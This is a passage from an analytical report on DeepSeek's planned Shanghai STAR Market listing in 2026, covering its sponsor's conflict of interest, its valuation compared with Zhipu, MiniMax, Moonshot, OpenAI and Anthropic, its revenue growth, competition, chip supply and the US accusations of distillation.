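A sponsor that owns shares in its client must review the conflict of interest and disclose it. If it owns more than 7%, it must bring in an unconnected sponsor to take the lead. CITIC owns far less. CPE, a private equity firm that CITIC Securities helped to found, invested through another fund in the partnership. Even if all of CPE's stake counted, the total would be 1.9%.

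The timing of CITIC's investment matters more than the size of its stake. A 2016 rule of the Securities Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body, bars a securities firm's investment subsidiary from buying into a company once the firm has signed up to work on the company's listing or has begun the work in substance, whichever comes first. CITIC was carrying out due diligence by 9 September, and the second-round partnership took in its investors' capital at the end of October. CITIC may have committed its money earlier, since DeepSeek had meant to sign the deal in August, but neither the date of that commitment nor the date CITIC started work is public. If CITIC invested after starting work, DeepSeek might need a different sponsor or CITIC might have to give up its stake. A firm of CITIC's size presumably checked this before investing a reported 8 billion yuan.

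Even a permitted stake affects CITIC's incentives. A 10% rise in DeepSeek's value adds 800 million yuan on paper to CITIC's investment, about four times the cost of Unitree's offering. The lock-up gives CITIC less reason to push for a high opening price, because it could not sell for years. But CITIC would still lose a lot of money if the listing failed, which could discourage it from reporting problems that might stop the listing, as its job requires.

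### Why Liang might want a listing

第一财经 recalls that Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list and that listing was not his aim. This does not rule out a listing for some other purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to apply within months of taking the first outside money.

One possible reason for the listing is to raise money. If DeepSeek sold 10% of the enlarged company at the second round's price, it would raise about 67 billion yuan, which would help pay for the data centre in Inner Mongolia. But unless enthusiasm for AI fades, Liang could probably raise more from private investors, who have so far accepted having no votes or published accounts.

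Keeping researchers is a better explanation, since only a listing would give them a market for their shares. But if employees hold their shares through Ningbo Cheng'en, which Liang controls, the three-year lock-up could also apply to them, which would prevent them from selling until 2030. A listing would still give them a date when they could sell, which DeepSeek cannot offer now.

The rule change probably affected the timing. Before June, a model developer with less than 50 million yuan in annual revenue had no clear way onto the STAR Market. The investors also stood to gain from a listing, and the reported exception to their lock-up suggests that they had discussed one with Liang by the time they signed.

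A listing, however, will make it harder for Liang to keep his promise to put research before revenue. DeepSeek would have to report every quarter, and thousands of shareholders would see how much it spends on research that may never make money. They could not outvote Liang, but they could sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt the employees he wants to keep.

### Why his rivals went to Hong Kong

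Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong within a day of each other in January 2026. Moonshot, which is still private, has reportedly leaned towards listing there too. Timing largely explains the first two companies' choice, since Hong Kong had had rules for technology companies with little revenue since 2023, whereas Shanghai's guideline for model developers came five months after their listings. Zhipu had registered for tutoring in Beijing in 2025 to prepare for a mainland listing but still chose Hong Kong, so a DeepSeek registration would not guarantee a Shanghai listing.

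Listing in Hong Kong also makes it easier to raise more money later. The six-month lock-up on Zhipu's first shareholders ended on 8 July. The next morning the company announced a sale of up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the last closing price, according to 钛媒体. By 13 July it had received HK$31.4 billion for 4.25% of the enlarged company. In Shanghai such a sale would need another round of approval, and a newly listed company normally has to wait at least six months, and often eighteen, before it can begin.

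Ownership also gives the companies reasons to list in different places. MiniMax's parent is registered in the Cayman Islands and has foreign shareholders, who can trade freely in Hong Kong but face restrictions on the mainland. DeepSeek is a mainland company, and its known investors put in yuan. Its state-backed shareholders could easily hold Shanghai shares, and a mainland prospectus would draw fewer questions from foreign lawyers about its chips.

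First-day jumps in Shanghai raise the value of existing shareholders' stakes, but they are a poor reason for DeepSeek to list there. When a share opens at five times its offer price, the company has sold its stock for a fifth of what buyers were willing to pay. DeepSeek gained from that gap through its stake in Unitree, but in its own offering it would raise less money because of it.

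## Whether the valuation is justified

In July, The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at just under $0.5 billion. The August valuation of $74 billion was about 150 times that figure. The ratio rises to about 160 if the valuation includes the money DeepSeek was then seeking.

On 24 September, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported that annualised revenue had doubled to $1 billion. The second round valued the company at about $90 billion including the new money, or about 90 times annualised revenue when the round closed. Liang gave investors the revenue figure at a meeting with strict confidentiality terms, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. The figure therefore came from a founder who was selling shares, and it reached the press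 through two unnamed people.

Annualised revenue is also a fragile measure for a company growing this fast. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* reported that DeepSeek took in about $71 million from January to July. At the July rate of about $42 million a month, July alone would account for nearly 60% of that total, and if June had matched it, the two months would exceed the total. The July rate must therefore reflect a sudden jump or a few very busy weeks. Annualising the seven-month total instead gives about $120 million and a valuation-to-revenue ratio of around 740.

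### Other AI companies in June 2026

The table compares six companies in the second half of June, when DeepSeek had just closed its first round and its main Chinese competitors all had a recent price. It converts Hong Kong dollars at 7.8 to the US dollar.

| Company | Type of price | Value (billion dollars) | Annualised revenue (billion dollars) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | stock market | 137 | 0.25 (March) | about 545 |
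| MiniMax | stock market | 25 | 0.15 (February) to 0.8 (August) | 31 to 165 |
| Moonshot | private, pre-money | 31.5 | just over 0.3 (June) | about 105 |
| DeepSeek | private, post-money | 52 | just under 0.5 (July) | about 105 |
| OpenAI | private | | | 34 |
| Anthropic | private | | | 22 |

The two market values come from 每日经济新闻, and Moonshot's figures come from 李's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (2026). The American ratios and Zhipu's revenue come from 虎嗅网's *智谱六个月内市值突破万亿港元，同期MiniMax股价腰斩* (2026), which gives Zhipu's ratio as about 500.

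Zhipu's ratio is too high because it compares a June market value with revenue from March. By September the company was reporting revenue of $1.8 billion a year, about seven times its March rate. On that revenue, its June market value would have been 76 times sales.

Investors valued DeepSeek and Moonshot at almost the same multiple of revenue, which suggests that they applied a similar standard to both. Both multiples were three to five times as high as those of the American companies. Some of that gap is normal, because a small company can double its sales more easily than a large one.

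OpenAI's ratio of valuation to annualised revenue has fallen since June, while Anthropic's is about the same. OpenAI reportedly raised money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026) and had annualised revenue of about $50 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026), a ratio of 25. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at about $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $81 billion (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026), so its ratio is about 19 at the offer price and 25 at $110 a share, which the stock passed on 1 December. DeepSeek's ratio of 90 is still more than three times as high.

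### Where the prices are not comparable

A company's stock-market value is its latest share price multiplied by all its shares, including those nobody can sell. In June less than a tenth of Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares were free to trade. On 22 June a few buyers competing for that small supply raised Zhipu's share price by as much as 42%, adding tens of billions of dollars to its value on paper. In July Zhipu sold shares at a discounted price that valued it at about HK$740 billion ($95 billion), close to DeepSeek's final valuation.

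DeepSeek negotiated its price with about 30 investors, who have no votes and may have to hold their shares for years. Buyers normally want a discount for such terms. If these investors got 20% off, a freely tradable DeepSeek share would have been worth a quarter more than they paid, and the comparable ratio would be about 112. We don't know how large a discount they got, if any. The private price also doesn't reflect the views of sceptics, because an investor who thinks DeepSeek is overvalued can only stay away, whereas holders of a listed share can sell it.

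EconoTimes warns that differences in how OpenAI and Anthropic account for revenue limit comparisons between them. Both companies publish or leak far more information than DeepSeek does.

### The case for the price

DeepSeek's revenue doubled in about two months. At the current valuation, another doubling would lower the ratio of valuation to revenue to 45, and revenue growth of 100% a year would bring it down to OpenAI's level in less than two years.

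However, the August price rise probably accounts for most of that doubling. The Information estimated that customers' costs rose to between 2.3 and 4.5 times their old level. If revenue only slightly more than doubled at those prices, customers were using about as many tokens as before, or fewer. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had not lost customers, which can be true even if some of them cut back. Still, DeepSeek was able to charge more, at least for a month. It cut prices again in September, so it has since needed more usage to keep revenue at $1 billion.

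The evidence on profit margins is more encouraging. *DeepSeek被曝冲刺5000亿元估值！年化营收达67亿* (江, 2026) reports a gross margin of 82.9% on API sales for the first seven months of the year, higher than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. DeepSeek's own figures for R1 imply a similar margin of 84%. The Information's July figure of "above 50%" probably included the free chatbot, which earns nothing.

DeepSeek still lost about 715 million yuan in those seven months, after losing 935 million in 2025. Its API gross profit was about 394 million yuan, so its other costs came to roughly 1.1 billion, or 1.9 billion a year. At September's revenue and the same margin, gross profit would be 5.6 billion yuan a year, enough to make the company profitable. Buying its Huawei chips would then return it to a loss, because a 40 billion yuan order spread over five years adds 8 billion a year to costs.

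DeepSeek also earns its revenue with less than 30% of its computing power, and uses the rest to train new models. If it sold all of its capacity at the same prices, revenue would be about $3.3 billion and the ratio would be 27. It could not do this for long, because its models would soon be out of date, but it could use some of its training chips to serve customers if it needed money. Its technical standing makes this more plausible, since its models were among the most used on OpenRouter before and after the August release.

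Scarcity is another factor, because few Chinese model developers have shares that anyone can buy. Economist Pan Helin told 每日经济新闻 that this had helped drive up Zhipu's price. Dina calculates that DeepSeek's valuation rose sevenfold between April and July, much faster than any plausible change in its business. In another article, Dina argues that American pressure on Chinese AI is drawing more money into the sector. DeepSeek turned investors away in the second round, so some buyers would have paid at least the agreed price.

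Many of the investors probably expect the share price to rise when DeepSeek lists. Zhipu was worth HK$52.8 billion at its January offer price and passed HK$1 trillion within six months. MiniMax's share price doubled on its first day. But a likely rise on listing, though a reason to buy the shares, is little evidence of what the business is worth. The investors also cannot sell until their lock-ups end, so they need the higher price to last until then.

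### What DeepSeek would have to earn by 2030

A rough test is to ask how much revenue would make DeepSeek worth 600 billion yuan ($89 billion) in 2030, when it should be a more mature company. Suppose investors then pay 10 times annual revenue. If a quarter of revenue were profit, that would be 40 times earnings, still a price for a growing business. DeepSeek would need

600 billion ÷ 10 = 60 billion yuan, or $8.9 billion a year.

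Revenue would have to grow from $1 billion in September 2026 by 73% a year for four years. Even then, investors in the second round would have made almost nothing. For them to earn 15% a year, DeepSeek would have to be worth about 1,050 billion yuan, which would require revenue of $15.5 billion and growth of 99% a year. The table shows the same calculation for a higher and a lower multiple. The calculation assumes that DeepSeek issues no more shares, although the company plans to.

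| Value as a multiple of revenue | Revenue needed for 600 billion yuan | Growth a year | Revenue needed for a 15% return | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $3.6 billion | 37% | $6.2 billion | 58% |
| 10 | $8.9 billion | 73% | $15.5 billion | 99% |
| 5 | $17.8 billion | 105% | $31.1 billion | 136% |

Demand for that much AI exists, since $8.9 billion is 11% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in November 2026. But DeepSeek's low prices make that revenue harder to reach. The developer in the earlier example pays $55 for a billion tokens on V4.1-Flash outside peak hours. At that rate, DeepSeek would have to sell about 440 trillion tokens a day to earn $8.9 billion a year, which is 55 times as many as OpenCode's users ran through V4-Flash on 1 August. If prices keep falling, as they usually have in this industry, it would have to sell even more.

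Liang's priorities make the target harder to reach. He told the investors in September that increasing revenue was still not DeepSeek's main concern. A company that pursued the 2030 figures could reach them, but DeepSeek's investors are relying on Liang's belief that sales will follow if the company puts other goals first.

### Objections to the price

The most basic objection is that DeepSeek publishes the weights of the models it sells access to, so other hosts can sell the same models. Some already offer V4.1-Flash for less, and *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) describes open-weight AI in general as losing money. DeepSeek's API margin answers this objection fairly well, because the company earned it while other hosts were free to undercut its prices, and the company's losses come from research. But the margin dates from before the August price rise, and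 higher prices make it easier for other hosts to compete. DeepSeek could also stop publishing its weights, but that would break Liang's promise and drive away some of the developers who chose it for its openness.

Rivals could take DeepSeek's customers with better models. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax all released strong open-weight models between June and December. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reports that Zhipu's model ranked second to Claude Fable 5 for web development. MiniMax's M4, released on 3 December, costs $0.80 for a million tokens of new input, $3.10 for output and $0.05 for cached input. The example developer would pay $315 a month for it, nearly six times as much as for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Zhipu is also competing in the low-cost market. In late August, 华尔街见闻 reported that it had released a light model to compete with DeepSeek's,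 running on 100,000 Chinese chips.

ByteDance and Alibaba are more dangerous rivals because they can fund AI from their other businesses and keep prices low for years. Alibaba also designs its own AI chips. DeepSeek has no comparable source of income, though it now has more than 100 billion yuan to spend. Its rivals' size may also help it. Tencent and Meituan, which own shares in DeepSeek, compete with ByteDance, Alibaba or both, so they have reason to buy from a supplier that does not run a rival app.

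The supply of chips limits DeepSeek's growth, however strong demand is. Liang told investors that DeepSeek's smaller models run well on gaming graphics cards and can handle most everyday tasks, which would leave the best chips for training. Huawei's chips could also help. MiniMax said that one Ascend 950DT produces 1,589 tokens a second with M4, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026). At that speed, one chip would produce 50 billion tokens a year, worth about $30,000 at DeepSeek's off-peak price, and the 160,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly wants would bring in $4.8 billion. Real clusters would produce less per chip because they are idle part of the time and use some chips to read input, but V4.1-Flash should run faster than M4 because it activates only a quarter as many parameters per output token. DeepSeek will therefore have enough chips for several billion dollars of sales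 if Huawei delivers, but the 2030 target looks very hard to reach if it doesn't.

Outsiders can check almost none of this, because DeepSeek publishes no accounts and gave even its investors little information. The best evidence for the valuation is that Tencent, CATL, Monolith and others, who had a right to financial information after the first round, bought again at a 42% higher price. They had seen more than anyone else outside the company, but the paper value of their existing stakes depended on the new price, so their judgement was not entirely neutral. 科创板日报 reported that at least one potential investor decided against investing after considering the likely return.

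The investors also have no votes, though with about a quarter of the shares between them they could not have overruled Liang anyway.

### The American accusations of distillation

On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs far less than discovering the same abilities through research. Anthropic had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in February.

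Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. How much it has helped Chinese developers is disputed, and the answer directly affects DeepSeek's value. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

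If the US official is right, DeepSeek's research is worth less than it seems, and its progress could slow when American companies get better at blocking it. Its published methods for cutting the cost of training and running models count against the strongest version of this claim, because a model's answers do not reveal how to build a smaller cache or a cheaper network. They are weaker evidence of where its models' coding and reasoning skills come from.

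DeepSeek could lose its American customers and find it harder to get Nvidia chips if Washington follows the accusation with sanctions. Investors seem to have accepted that commercial risk, since most of the second round's money came in after 8 September and the price did not fall. A White House official has separately accused Moonshot of training its K3 model on restricted Nvidia chips. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reported that Moonshot was nevertheless seeking new money at a valuation of $50 billion, up from $35 billion.

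### The autumn fall in AI shares

American AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November alone, leaving it about 12% below its October record. Weaker sentiment also affected private valuations. OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but settled for $1.25 trillion, 11% less (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Anthropic's offer price valued the company at a quarter less than the $2 trillion expected earlier, though its shares had made up the difference by 1 December.

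Chinese AI shares also fell, but not at the same times as American ones. Part of Zhipu's decline came well before the autumn. Its market value had dropped from over HK$1 trillion to below HK$800 billion by 2 July, just before its first lock-up expired. On 15 October Zhipu and MiniMax each lost more than 10%, and Unitree's shares hit their low. Unitree's shares then doubled by 10 November, although the Nasdaq had its worst day during that period.

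The share prices of MiniMax and Zhipu are a poor guide to what DeepSeek is worth because they can move so much within hours. Both recovered at the end of November, rising more than 20% on 27 November, according to 第一财经's *智谱、MINIMAX双双涨超20%* (2026). On the morning of 4 December, after MiniMax released M4, MiniMax was up 48% and Zhipu 20% at one point, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). 东方财富网's *港股AI概念走强，MiniMax发布2.74万亿参数旗舰模型M4* (2026) gives rises of 15% and 7% for the same morning.

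DeepSeek's price has not changed since August, although the investors' capital arrived only at the end of October, after the falls in Zhipu and MiniMax. That is some evidence of confidence, but many investors had probably agreed to the price weeks earlier and would have risked losing their places by trying to renegotiate. By 5 December there were no reports of a later sale, or of an investor writing its stake up or down. An 11% cut like OpenAI's would have left DeepSeek's post-money valuation at about 540 billion yuan, still more than 50% above the price in June.
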